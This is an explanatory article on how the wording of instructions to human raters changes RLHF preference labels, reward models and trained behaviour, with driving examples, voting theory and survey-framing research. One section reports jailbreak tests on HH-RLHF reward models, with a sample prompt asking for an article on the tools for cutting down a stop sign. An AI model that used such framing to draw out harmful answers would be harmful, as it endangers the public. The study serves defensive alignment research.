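# How the wording of instructions to human raters shapes the preferences used to train AI

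## From an instruction to a trained system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. A developer shows people two things the system has done, asks which is better, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. A second model learns to predict their answers, and the developer trains the system to get high scores from that model. Early work dealt mostly with simulated robots and video games. Developers have since used the method to build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023).

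Raters are the people who judge the AI's behaviour. They work from an instruction, which is everything the developer tells them in words: the question, the definitions of its terms, what matters most, and what the exercise is for. Raters may judge the same behaviour differently if the question changes.

A rater can give different answers about the same two clips depending on the question. Suppose both clips show a self-driving car coming up behind a cyclist. In clip A, the car passes fast and leaves little room. In clip B, it slows down, waits, and swings wide. If asked which she prefers, the rater says she would rather ride in A, because she is in a hurry and nobody got hurt. If asked which is safer, she readily picks B. If asked which is better driving, she has to think, because "better" might cover smoothness and decisiveness as well as caution, and she settles on B without much conviction.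 Her answers don't contradict each other, since people can prefer the quicker ride and know that it is riskier.

The example is invented, but researchers do ask such questions together. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), which studied how cars might learn driving preferences from people, participants rated a car's trajectory on four statements: it matched what they wanted the car to do, it was what they would expect, they would like to ride in the car, and it had the right combination of safety and efficiency. A passenger could agree that the car did what they wanted but disagree that it had the right combination of safety and efficiency.

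### One answer, followed through

Suppose the developer asked which clip the rater prefers, and she picked A. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how such an answer becomes behaviour. Raters watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose one clip, "tie" or "can't tell". Every judgment except "can't tell" went into a database as a record of the first clip, the second clip and a preference label, μ, which puts all its weight on the chosen clip or splits it evenly for a tie. The rater's answer about the cyclist is stored as (A, B, A preferred).

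The next step is the reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to each moment of behaviour. Adding up those numbers over a clip gives the clip's total, R. Nobody tells the network what the numbers should be. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends on the gap between the two totals:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

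This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. If the totals are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of three points makes it 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both clips' totals doesn't change it.

Training adjusts the network until its predicted chances fit the labels. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, summed over the whole database D:

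$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(A,\,B,\,\mu)\, \in\, D} \big[\, \mu(A) \log P(A \succ B) + \mu(B) \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

Each record adds to the loss the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the model gave A a 73% chance and the rater chose A, the record adds 0.31. If she chose B, it adds 1.31, and training will shift the scores towards B.

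The sum runs over A, B and μ, and doesn't include the question "Which do you prefer?" If the developer had asked which clip is safer, the record would read (A, B, B preferred), and the same arithmetic would push the score of B above that of A. This omission continued after 2017. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) write the standard loss over the same three-part record, and they treat the question as something an experimenter can change while keeping everything else fixed.

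The notation for language models can mislead on this point. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a course lecture, makes both the prediction and the scores depend on a further term, x. With A and B now standing for two written answers, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x, A) - R(x, B))}}$$

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states explicitly that x is the user's query, such as "Explain inflation to a child." The question put to the rater, such as "Choose the more helpful answer," is not part of x and has no symbol of its own.

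The wording's influence matters little if every rater works from the same unchanging instruction. The reward model then predicts how people answer that particular question, and anyone who knows the question can interpret the scores accordingly. Problems arise when people forget the question or pool answers to several questions in one dataset. If one rater chooses A and another chooses B from the same pair, training pulls the two scores together, whether the raters found the choice close or were answering different questions. If the questions differed, the resulting compromise depends on how many raters answered each one.

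In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy, the rule that the system in training uses to choose actions, to collect as much predicted reward as possible. Christiano and colleagues ran all the steps at once, continually generating new clips from the policy, having raters compare a selection of them, and refitting the reward model. With language models, developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this penalty in its description of the standard pipeline.

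A few thousand comparisons like this one could teach a car to brush past cyclists, though a single one would not. The raters in the 2017 experiments gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments, and the reward model scored the rest, so each answer affects a lot of behaviour that no human looked at. Our rater also thought that B was safer, but nobody asked her which was safer, so the car cannot learn this from her label.

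### Why developers ask people at all

The alternative is to program the reward by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work with Christiano, argued against this because a simple stand-in for a complex goal can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behaviour.

Driving shows how wrong a hand-written reward can go. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, collected reward functions from published research and tested them on two imaginary trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. The researchers could work out scores for nine of the functions, and seven of the nine gave the crash a higher score, which their designers surely did not intend. A good drive involves progress, time, the law, fuel, comfort and the safety of everyone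 nearby, and a programmer has to measure each of these and decide how to weigh them against one another. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, only a manual approach built on eight sanity checks that are hard to carry out in a domain this complex.

Yet almost any passenger could rank those two trips. Knox and colleagues observe that people find it difficult to score behaviour consistently, but that it is sometimes easy to say which of two trajectories is better. Christiano and colleagues had no formula for a backflip, so they trained a simulated robot called Hopper to do one by comparing pairs of clips of its movements. After 900 comparisons and less than an hour, it could flip, land upright and do it again.

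In such a case, a goal in ordinary language replaces the formula. This is an advantage, since "do a backflip" takes no engineering to write. It also means that the goal now depends on how the sentence is worded and how raters interpret it.

### The contractor instructions of 2017

Christiano and colleagues published the short instructions they gave their contractors, who were to select the clip in which "better things happen". That phrase offers very little guidance on its own, so the instructions also described good and bad behaviour for each task. For Ant, a simulated walking robot, the first priority was that the robot should be standing upright or, failing that, that its centre should be as high as possible. If both robots were upright, or neither was, contractors were to choose the one moving faster to the right.

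Between them, the guides for the robots and the Atari games contain every part that an instruction commonly has:

| Part of an instruction | Example from the 2017 guidance |
|---|---|
| Elicitation question (the single question answered about each pair) | In which clip do better things happen? |
| Definitions | The "center" of the Walker robot is the joint where its three limbs meet |
| Order of priorities | For Ant, posture comes first and speed only breaks ties |
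| Examples | A clip of the AI shooting an enemy ship beats a clip of it getting shot |
| Stated purpose | The rater is trying to teach an AI to play Atari games |
| Rater training | Play the game yourself for five minutes before giving feedback |

Some minor rules matter more than they seem to. Contractors had to judge only what they saw in the clip and, in the Atari games, ignore how the AI had got into its situation. This matches the formula, which adds up reward only over the moments shown. Contractors also had to keep "can't tell" answers to a minimum, which affects how many hard cases reach the database.

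The wording of the instructions may have affected the trained system on the Ant task, where human feedback clearly beat artificial feedback computed from the task's true reward. Christiano and colleagues wrote that this was apparently because raters were asked to prefer an upright robot. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was cruder and helped less. The human result comes from a single run, so it is suggestive at best.

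The contrast is starker in the racing game Enduro. Under the ordinary guidance, the goal was to overtake as many cars as possible. Raters tended to reward any progress towards passing cars, and the agent learned to pass them. In "even mode", raters were told to favour clips in which the car neither passed others nor got passed, and the agent learned to stay almost exactly level with the traffic for much of the game. Both agents were trained with the same method, but the comparison was not a test of wording. The goals differed on purpose, the researchers themselves supplied the feedback for the even-mode agent, and that agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons, while the ordinary runs used 5,500. The Enduro results show that an instruction can completely redirect a system, but not how much difference a small rewording would make.

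Instructions have grown more elaborate since. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo asked trained raters to score possible trajectories in rare and difficult traffic situations. Every trajectory starts with ten points. It loses two for a fault of safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more at their discretion when faults pile up. They must count near-misses as well as collisions as safety faults, so before any discretionary deductions, a near-miss loses as many points as needless braking and inefficiency combined. Programmers struggled to write this kind of trade-off by hand, and here the raters' guidance sets it. The trade-off also reached a trained system, because the makers of a driving model called Poutine used a score built from these ratings as its reward. Outsiders can seldom trace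 this path for chatbots because, as Lambert notes, labs normally keep their raters' instructions private.

### Wording effects, errors and disagreements

A wording effect is a change in preference labels caused by changing the instruction while keeping the items the same. Labels also vary for reasons unrelated to the instruction, and the two kinds of variation are easy to confuse.

Raters sometimes look away or hit the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, so even a pair in which one option is clearly better should get the wrong label about one time in twenty. These errors don't favor any particular kind of answer, and collecting more labels reduces their effect.

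Raters also disagree with each other. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) gives the example of being stuck behind a slower car, where an aggressive driver may want to change lanes and overtake, while a more cautious one would rather slow down. Both may understand the question perfectly, and each may answer it the same way every time. More labels will not remove the disagreement, and arguably nothing should, since the two people want different things.

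Like disagreement, the wording of instructions shifts labels in a particular direction, but this shift comes from the developer's text. If a developer asks a thousand raters which clip they prefer and another thousand which clip is safer, the two sets of labels may tend to favor opposite clips, even if everyone answers carefully. Collecting more labels under either wording only gives a more precise answer to the question those raters were asked.

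Raters who read the same word differently can appear to disagree about values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Checking each rater for consistency does not expose the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that if the values really differ, it may be right to fit the system to different users, but if the readings differ, the developer should fix the question. They also grant that where one answer is clearly better than the other, most raters probably hold stable preferences, and it is reasonable to treat the labels as preferences, as developers usually do.

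A reward model can predict raters' labels perfectly and still represent the wrong thing. Suppose a developer wants safe driving but asks raters which driving they prefer. If the raters prefer a fast, close pass, a model that predicts their answers perfectly will give that pass a higher reward than a safer one. Testing how well the model predicts labels therefore doesn't measure its fidelity, which is how well a learned reward represents what it was meant to represent.

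Even careful studies can ask raters a question that doesn't match the study's aim. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) used a survey of 21 people to check whether an automatic ranking of driving trajectories, designed around safety, looked reasonable to human observers. The participants compared pairs of videos and chose the "preferable" trajectory by their own judgment. If a participant chose a brisk manoeuvre that the ranking placed second, her choice alone would not show whether the ranking was wrong or she had weighed something besides safety.

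Fidelity also requires an agreed target, and there is none. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, shows that developers variously treat raters' answers as a stand-in for the developers' own judgment, as evidence about a fact or a community's views, or as a decision the raters have the authority to make.

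## A formal account of what wording changes

Suppose that a rater judges a driving clip on two things, how fast the trip goes and how safe it is. She gives each a weight and adds them up. For a clip x and a question q, her score is

$$S_q(x) = w_{\text{speed}}(q) \cdot \text{speed}(x) + w_{\text{safety}}(q) \cdot \text{safety}(x)$$

The weights the rater gives to a clip's speed and safety depend on the developer's question, because its wording can draw her attention to one feature or state that it matters more. The clip's speed and safety stay the same whatever the question. When she compares two clips, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between their scores into the probability that she chooses each one.

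The model is an illustration, and nobody has measured the weights used below. Its form is common. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) both write each person's utility as a weighted sum of features. They let the weights vary from person to person, but this model lets the same person's weights vary with the question.

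A weighted sum keeps the arithmetic easy to follow, but it leaves out some of the complexity of real judgments. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that features interact, since the best length for a response depends on whether the task is a summary or a piece of creative writing. A question may also change what raters judge, for example from the reward collected during a clip (its partial return) to how far the decisions in it fall short of the best ones (their regret).

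### Three clips and two questions

We can add a clip C, in which the car barely moves, to the two clips of the car and the cyclist. The neutral question, "Which do you prefer?", gives speed and safety a weight of 1 each. The second question adds "Remember that safety comes first", which lowers the weight on speed to 0.5 and raises the weight on safety to 2.

| Clip | Speed | Safety | Score, neutral question | Score, safety-first question |
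|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: passes fast and close | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| B: waits, then swings wide | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| C: barely moves | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |

Under the neutral question, A leads B by one point, so the rater chooses A 73% of the time. Under the safety-first question, A trails by one point and she chooses it 27% of the time. The gap between the two clips is

$$S_q(A) - S_q(B) = 2\,w_{\text{speed}}(q) - w_{\text{safety}}(q)$$

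A is therefore the favourite only when twice the speed weight exceeds the safety weight. If A were both faster and safer than B, A would be the favourite under any wording that kept both weights positive. In this model, wording can reverse a preference only when the options involve a trade-off.

### From labels to behaviour

Training favours the behaviour with the highest reward, which is A under the neutral reward and C under the safety-first reward, where C beats B by 2.5 points. The developer who added the reminder about safety probably hoped for B but got C, a car that hardly moves, much like the car that never left its parking space in the test by Knox and colleagues. The reward model is accurate, because raters with these weights would choose C over B.

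A much smaller change in the labels can have the same result. If the speed weight stays at 1 and the safety weight rises from 1 to 1.3, raters choose A over B 67% of the time instead of 73%. A developer who looked only at that pair would hardly notice the change. The scores are now 4.3 for A, 3.6 for B and 4.55 for C, so C is now the best available behaviour.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model softens the jump. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the standard solution for the best policy under such a penalty. Writing π for the trained policy, π₀ for the starting policy and β for the strength of the penalty, it is

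$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting policy drives in each of the three ways equally often. With β at 1, the small change in the safety weight lowers the share of A from 51% to 36% and raises the share of C from 31% to 46%. With β at 0.1, the same change takes the policy from choosing A 99% of the time to choosing C 92% of the time. A slight change of emphasis therefore matters more when the developer restrains the optimisation less.

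The outcome also depends on which clips raters have seen. If they only compare A with B, the developer can infer from a 73% share for A that twice the speed weight minus the safety weight equals 1. Weights of 1 and 1 satisfy that, and so do weights of 2 and 3, which would give A 9 points, B 8 and C 10.5. The same labels could therefore produce a car that passes cyclists fast or one that barely moves. Christiano and colleagues reduced this danger by having raters compare new clips as the policy changed, so that raters could judge behavior like C once the policy started showing it.

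### When two questions share one dataset

Suppose half the labels come from the neutral question and half from the safety-first question, and nobody records which is which. A wins 73% of its comparisons against B in one half and 27% in the other, so it wins 50% overall. A reward model fitted to these labels gives A and B the same score. Anyone reading the scores would conclude that raters were indifferent, though each group clearly favoured one of the two.

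In the pooled labels, A and B split their comparisons with each other evenly, but A beats C 33% of the time and B beats C 23% of the time. No set of three scores can reproduce these shares, because the even split requires A and B to have equal scores, and they would then do equally well against C. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of different ones. If all three pairs occur equally often, the best-fitting model predicts that A beats B 54% of the time, because A did better against C.

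Wojtowicz and colleagues studied a system that is trained on pooled labels and chooses at random in proportion to its fitted preferences. They found that if utilities are weighted sums of features and the system faces the same mix of queries in use as in training, its average effect on people is the same as if it answered each query by copying the choice of one of that query's labellers, picked at random. For wording, this means the pooled system would act, on average, as if it tossed a coin to decide which of the two questions to answer, which few developers would choose on purpose.

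### Hidden context and the Borda count

A system that always takes the highest-scoring option needs a different analysis, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) provide one in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but does not reach the reward model. This can include a rater's identity, her mood or the objective she had in mind. They note that raters who interpret the instructions differently may be labelling for different objectives without anyone recording it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) gives the rubric, the written criteria for judging, as another example of hidden context.

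Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on such data ranks options by their Borda count, a score from the theory of voting. Up to a scaling that leaves the ranking alone, an option's Borda count is the sum of its chances of winning against each of the other options. The reason lies in the loss function. At its lowest point, a small change in any option's reward no longer improves the fit, which gives one equation for each option a:

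$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a) - R(c))}} = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a, c)$$

Here p(a, c) is the share of comparisons between a and c in which raters choose a. The left side is the total wins that the reward model predicts for a, and the right side is a's total in the data. Predicted wins rise with reward, so an option with more wins must get a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited labels, a reward model that can give every option any score, and raters who compare every pair equally often.

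The worked example shows how this can conflict with the raters' average scores. For simplicity, suppose raters always choose the clip with the higher score, and 75% of the labels for every pair come from the neutral question. Those labels rank A first, C second and B third. The other 25% rank C first, B second and A third. A beats each of the other clips 75% of the time, so its Borda score is 1.5. C always beats B and beats A 25% of the time, so it scores 1.25. B never beats C and beats A 25% of the time, so it scores 0.25. The reward model therefore ranks A first.

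Averaging the underlying scores puts C first with 4.375, followed by A with 3.875 and B with 3.375. The winners differ because a Borda count records only wins and losses, not their margins. C loses to A by half a point under the neutral question but wins by three and a half points under the safety-first question.

The split between the two questions now matters a great deal, even though nobody's answers change:

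| Share of labels from the neutral question | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip that beats each of the others in most labels | A | A | A |
| Clip with the highest Borda count, which training favours | C | A | A |
| Clip with the highest average score | C | C | A |

In the first column, training overrides the majority by ranking A second, even though A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other clips. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with colours, where three out of five people prefer blue to everything else but the Borda count picks red. In the table, the top-ranked clip switches from C to A when the neutral share passes two-thirds. A developer who sent out a few more batches with one instruction than with the other could cross that threshold without deciding anything about how the car should drive.

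It is debatable whether the average would be a better guide. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat it as a well-understood benchmark and give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Counting wins therefore ranks responses that mention the grant lower, although the grant matters enormously to the few who need it. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Averaging across wordings also gives one point under the neutral question the same weight as one point under the safety-first question, and nothing in the labels shows that the two are equivalent. Neither the average nor the count of wins is useful to a developer who only wanted answers to one of the questions.

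Hidden context doesn't always harm the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model still ranks options by their average scores if hidden context adds the same sort of random noise to each option independently. A rater's passing moods might work roughly like that. Changing the question doesn't, because its effect on an option's score depends on the option's features. Switching to the safety-first question lowers A's score by half a point and raises C's by three and a half.

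The mix of clips also matters. Shirali and colleagues point out that an option's Borda count depends on which others it is compared with, however much data there is. In the example with 75% neutral labels, C would overtake A if clips like B made up more than half of those drawn for comparison, because C always beats B and A sometimes loses to it. Shirali and colleagues also estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option came up for comparison could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top option in 136. The comparisons were simulated from survey answers, so the results show that ordinary disagreement is enough to cause reversals, but not how often reversals occur in training data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes more generally that pooling comparisons produces a score shaped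 by the sampling, the label model and the loss function, rather than a neutral human preference.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their account on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations from the AI developer Anthropic. Raters had judged one half of the dataset for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, under separate instructions. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves together, without indicating which objective each label reflected.

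They then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which a model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary helpfulness comparisons on which the model agreed with the human raters. Guessing would get about 50%.

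| Labels used | Kind of reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Distributional (mean and variance), cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Distributional (categorical), cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The two instructions produced very different rewards. The model trained on harmlessness labels almost never scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one, but it was useless for judging helpfulness. The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but still scored the harmful response higher for a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that merging the two objectives into one score is one cause of jailbreaks.

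The experiment has two limitations as evidence about wording. The two halves of the dataset contain different kinds of prompts, so the reward models differ in both the prompts their raters saw and what they were asked to judge. The researchers also scored ready-made responses rather than training a chatbot on any of these rewards, so the jailbreak rates describe only the reward models.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. One version fits a mean and a variance, and the other, the categorical version, spreads probability over a fixed set of scores. A wide range suggests that something unrecorded affects how people judge the response. The researchers summarise this with r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves account for. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the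 helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two together. The categorical version's r² values were lower but also dropped when the labels were combined, and its value for the harmlessness labels alone was also 0.53. A single r² is therefore hard to interpret, but a fall after merging two batches of labels is a useful sign that raters may have been answering different questions.

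Developers can also use the ranges to train more cautiously, by rewarding each response according to the low end of its range. In one example, a user asks for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The standard model scored the response that complied higher than the refusal. The distributional model also gave that response the higher average, but with a much wider range, so its low end fell below that of the refusal. The benefit comes from this caution, since without it both distributional models did worse than the standard one, with jailbreak rates of 30.5% and 32.1%.

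The cautious rule penalises any disagreement between the two objectives. This helps with jailbreaks, where the objectives disagree mostly on harmful responses. In another dataset, the rule could just as well penalise a good answer that only one group of raters had the right instruction to recognise.

### Later attempts to deal with pooled labels

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns people who want different things, but the mathematics also covers people who answered different questions. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the pooled reward as the utility of a "mythical" user who need not resemble anyone. They measure the loss by dividing the best average utility a system could give its users by the average utility it does give them, in the worst case. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and people choose an option worth 1 over an option worth 0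 about 99% of the time. If each person contributes a single comparison, for any training method there is some population in which users get only about 40% of the achievable utility. Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee than the best method they studied, Nash Learning from Human Feedback, which seeks a policy that no rival beats in head-to-head comparisons. Typical losses may be far smaller than these worst cases.

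*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy found a way to reweight the Bradley-Terry loss so that the learned ranking respects unanimous preferences and consistent majorities. With 60% neutral labels, such a method should put A first, but it still could not detect that the majority and minority had answered different questions.

Another approach is to infer the hidden context from the labels. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that simple pairwise choices cannot identify the different types of rater in a mixed group, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses. Shirali and colleagues show that even linking two labels from the same person helps, because it lets a developer estimate how much people differ. Wording is easier to handle than personality because the developer wrote the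 question and can record it instead of inferring it from the answers.

### What labels from one wording cannot reveal

Suppose that a developer asks only the safety-first question and finds that weights of 0.5 and 2 fit the labels perfectly. Perhaps the raters care equally about speed and safety, and the question halved one weight and doubled the other. Or perhaps they already cared four times as much about safety, and the question had no effect. If v stands for a rater's own weight on a feature and m for the question's influence on it, the developer observes only the product:

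$$w_i(q) = v_i \times m_i(q)$$

The 0.5 for speed and the 2 for safety could be 1 × 0.5 and 1 × 2, or they could be 0.5 × 1 and 2 × 1. Both explanations predict the same answer to every comparison, so we can't tell them apart however many labels we collect under that question. Without the reminder, though, passengers would choose A under the first explanation and C under the second.

The developer can settle this by randomly assigning raters to the neutral question or the safety-first question and showing both groups the same clips. With enough raters, the two groups should hold nearly the same values on average, so a difference between their fitted weights must come from the wording. If the neutral group's weights are 1 and 1, the developer can rule out that the safety-first question had no effect. However, the comparison measures only the difference between the two questions' effects. "Which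 do you prefer?" may also influence the answers, and testing it against one other wording won't show whether it does.

Inferring people's preferences from the effect of a wording requires further assumptions, which Goldin and Reck (2018) set out in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*. They study choices that vary with a "frame", a feature of the situation that has no bearing on what people want. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. If the default never pushes anyone toward the opposite choice, 40% would share their data under either rule, 35% would refuse under either, and 25% go along with the default. If the customers who choose the same way under both rules are also choosing what they want, 53% of them prefer to share. Among all customers, the figure could be anywhere from 40% to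 65%, depending on what the other 25% want.

People swayed by a frame may want different things from everyone else. When Goldin and Reck applied their method to enrolment in workplace pensions, they found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to their preference for joining the plan.

The method carries over to raters only when two wordings are meant as the same question. "Which clip is better?" and "Which clip do you prefer?" might qualify if the developer treats them as interchangeable, but "Which clip is safer?" is a different question. Randomly assigning raters to that wording or one of the others would still measure how much the labels change, but the answers would not reflect a single preference.

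Recording the question is not enough if each question always comes with its own kind of item. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar demonstrated this using a version of HH-RLHF to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial labels, giving every pair one label for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They trained reward models that received the objective as an input, and varied how often it matched the type of prompt. When the two always matched, as in the original dataset, every model scored below 55% on pairs where they did not match, barely better than guessing. The models could not learn whether the objective or the type of prompt explained the labels. Accuracy rose as the objective and prompt type matched less regularly, and models that kept the two objectives more separate internally did better.

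To measure the effect of a wording, a developer therefore has to vary the question independently of the clips and store it with every answer. The record of the fast pass would then be (A, B, A preferred, "Which do you prefer?").

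## What survey and decision research shows about question wording

For decades, survey researchers have run split-ballot experiments, which compare question wordings on randomly assigned groups. In an early example from 1941, Rugg reported how Americans answered two versions of a question about free speech. One read, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other replaced "allow" with "forbid".

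Anyone unwilling to allow the speeches should be willing to forbid them, so both versions of the question should find equal support for a ban. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports that 62% answered no to "allow" but only 46% answered yes to "forbid". CBS News gives the figures as 75% and 54%, probably because it leaves out people with no opinion. Changing one verb therefore changed support for a ban by 16 or 21 points. Macmillan's textbook figure *It Depends How You Ask* quotes Rugg's explanation that "forbid" "makes the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". In the weighted sum, "forbid" puts more weight on liberty, while the speeches stay the same.

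Schuman and Presser ran experiments in the 1970s comparing questions that used "forbid" with questions that used "allow". Klein and colleagues later tested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, and the effect of this wording was one of the ten that they reproduced consistently.

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman published a problem in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. In one version, Program A will save 200 of them, while Program B has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second version describes the same programs by how many people die, so under Program A, 400 people will die. Both programs save 200 people on average. People tended to choose the certain result when they read about lives saved and to gamble when they read about deaths.

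Other effects have replicated less well. Klein and colleagues could not reproduce two experiments in which a picture of a flag or of banknotes had appeared to shift people's political views. *Many Labs 2* (2018), a follow-up project, repeated a study of 77 people who read about a water shortage. In the original study, calling those affected "consumers" instead of "individuals" lowered readers' trust in them by 1.25 points on a rating scale. In the repeat, with 6,608 people, it lowered trust by only 0.18 points, which suggests that the small study had greatly exaggerated the effect.

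### A word that matters in some countries

Schuman and Presser also compared asking whether someone should be "allowed to speak" against churches and religion with asking whether they should be "allowed the freedom to speak". In a 1974 telephone survey, adding "the freedom" raised support from 65.8% to 71.7%. In *Lack of replication or generalization?* (2022), Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries.

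| Country | Change in support, percentage points | "Free" or "freedom" in the national anthem |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (two samples) | +8.0 and +4.3 | Yes |
| Taiwan | +5.8 | Yes |
| Netherlands | +4.1 | Yes |
| Canada | +3.5 | Yes |
| United States | +2.8 | Yes |
| Norway | +1.9 (not significant) | No |
| Sweden | +1.2 (not significant) | Yes |
| Denmark | +0.5 (not significant) | No |
| Iceland | −0.1 (not significant) | No |
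| United Kingdom | −0.2 (not significant) | No |
| France | −0.9 (not significant) | No |

Silber and colleagues think the extra word has an effect where people value freedom. In the eight countries with survey data on values, the effect was larger where people valued freedom more. The national anthem provided a rougher measure for all 11 countries. Eight countries is a small sample for this test, and there was little room for any effect because 79% to 94% of people would have permitted the speech without the extra word.

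In the countries where the word changed people's answers, it had less effect on highly educated people. Silber and colleagues suggest that these people already recognized that the question was about freedom. If so, a value word most influences people who hold the value but weren't thinking about it. A reminder about safety could then affect two teams of raters differently, even if both read it carefully.

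### Choosing, rejecting and pricing

Shafir proposed in 1993 that people look for strengths when they choose an option and for faults when they reject one. If a car drives superbly in a clip but makes one bad mistake, raters might then choose that clip both when asked "Which is better?" and when asked "Which is worse?" Researchers have since had difficulty reproducing the effect, so it is at most a hypothesis about raters.

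Lichtenstein and Slovic described a different kind of reversal in 1971. People may prefer A when they choose directly between A and B, yet give B the higher number when they value each separately. In their experiments, many people preferred to play a bet with a good chance of a small win, but put a higher price on one with a small chance of a large win. The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amount of money at stake.

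Developers use both kinds of question. Christiano and colleagues collected choices, and Waymo collected scores. If raters' judgments of driving reverse in the same way, the two methods could rank some trajectories differently even with the same raters.

### Telling people what to consider

The closest parallel to a reminder about safety is an experiment on food. A team at the California Institute of Technology recruited 33 people who were not dieting and had them go without food for three hours. The team then scanned their brains while showing them pictures of 180 foods, ranging from candy bars to broccoli. Participants said whether they wanted to eat each food at the end of the experiment, on a four-point scale from "strong no" to "strong yes". The researchers then drew one trial at random, and anyone who had said yes to that food had to eat it.

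The instruction could change after every ten foods. Participants had to consider a food's healthiness, its taste, or whatever came naturally to mind before choosing, and they made 60 choices under each instruction. The researchers stressed that people should make the choice they preferred, whatever the instruction. Afterwards, participants rated every food for taste and healthiness, so the researchers could estimate how much each quality counted in the choices. The estimate uses the same weighted sum as the driving example, with taste and health in place of speed and safety, but the weights come from real choices.

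Healthiness influenced participants' choices more under the health instruction than under the natural one, and taste influenced them less. Participants said yes to 34% of the foods under the health instruction, compared with 50% under the natural one. They turned down more unhealthy foods, including tasty ones, and accepted more healthy foods that they found untasty. Their choices about foods that were both healthy and tasty did not change significantly.

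The taste instruction had a much smaller effect. It reduced the weight on health but did not significantly increase the weight on taste, and people accepted about the same foods as under the natural instruction. The researchers suggest that participants already cared so much about taste that drawing attention to it made little difference. Similarly, a safety reminder might have a large effect on raters who were mostly watching the car's progress but little effect on those already watching for danger.

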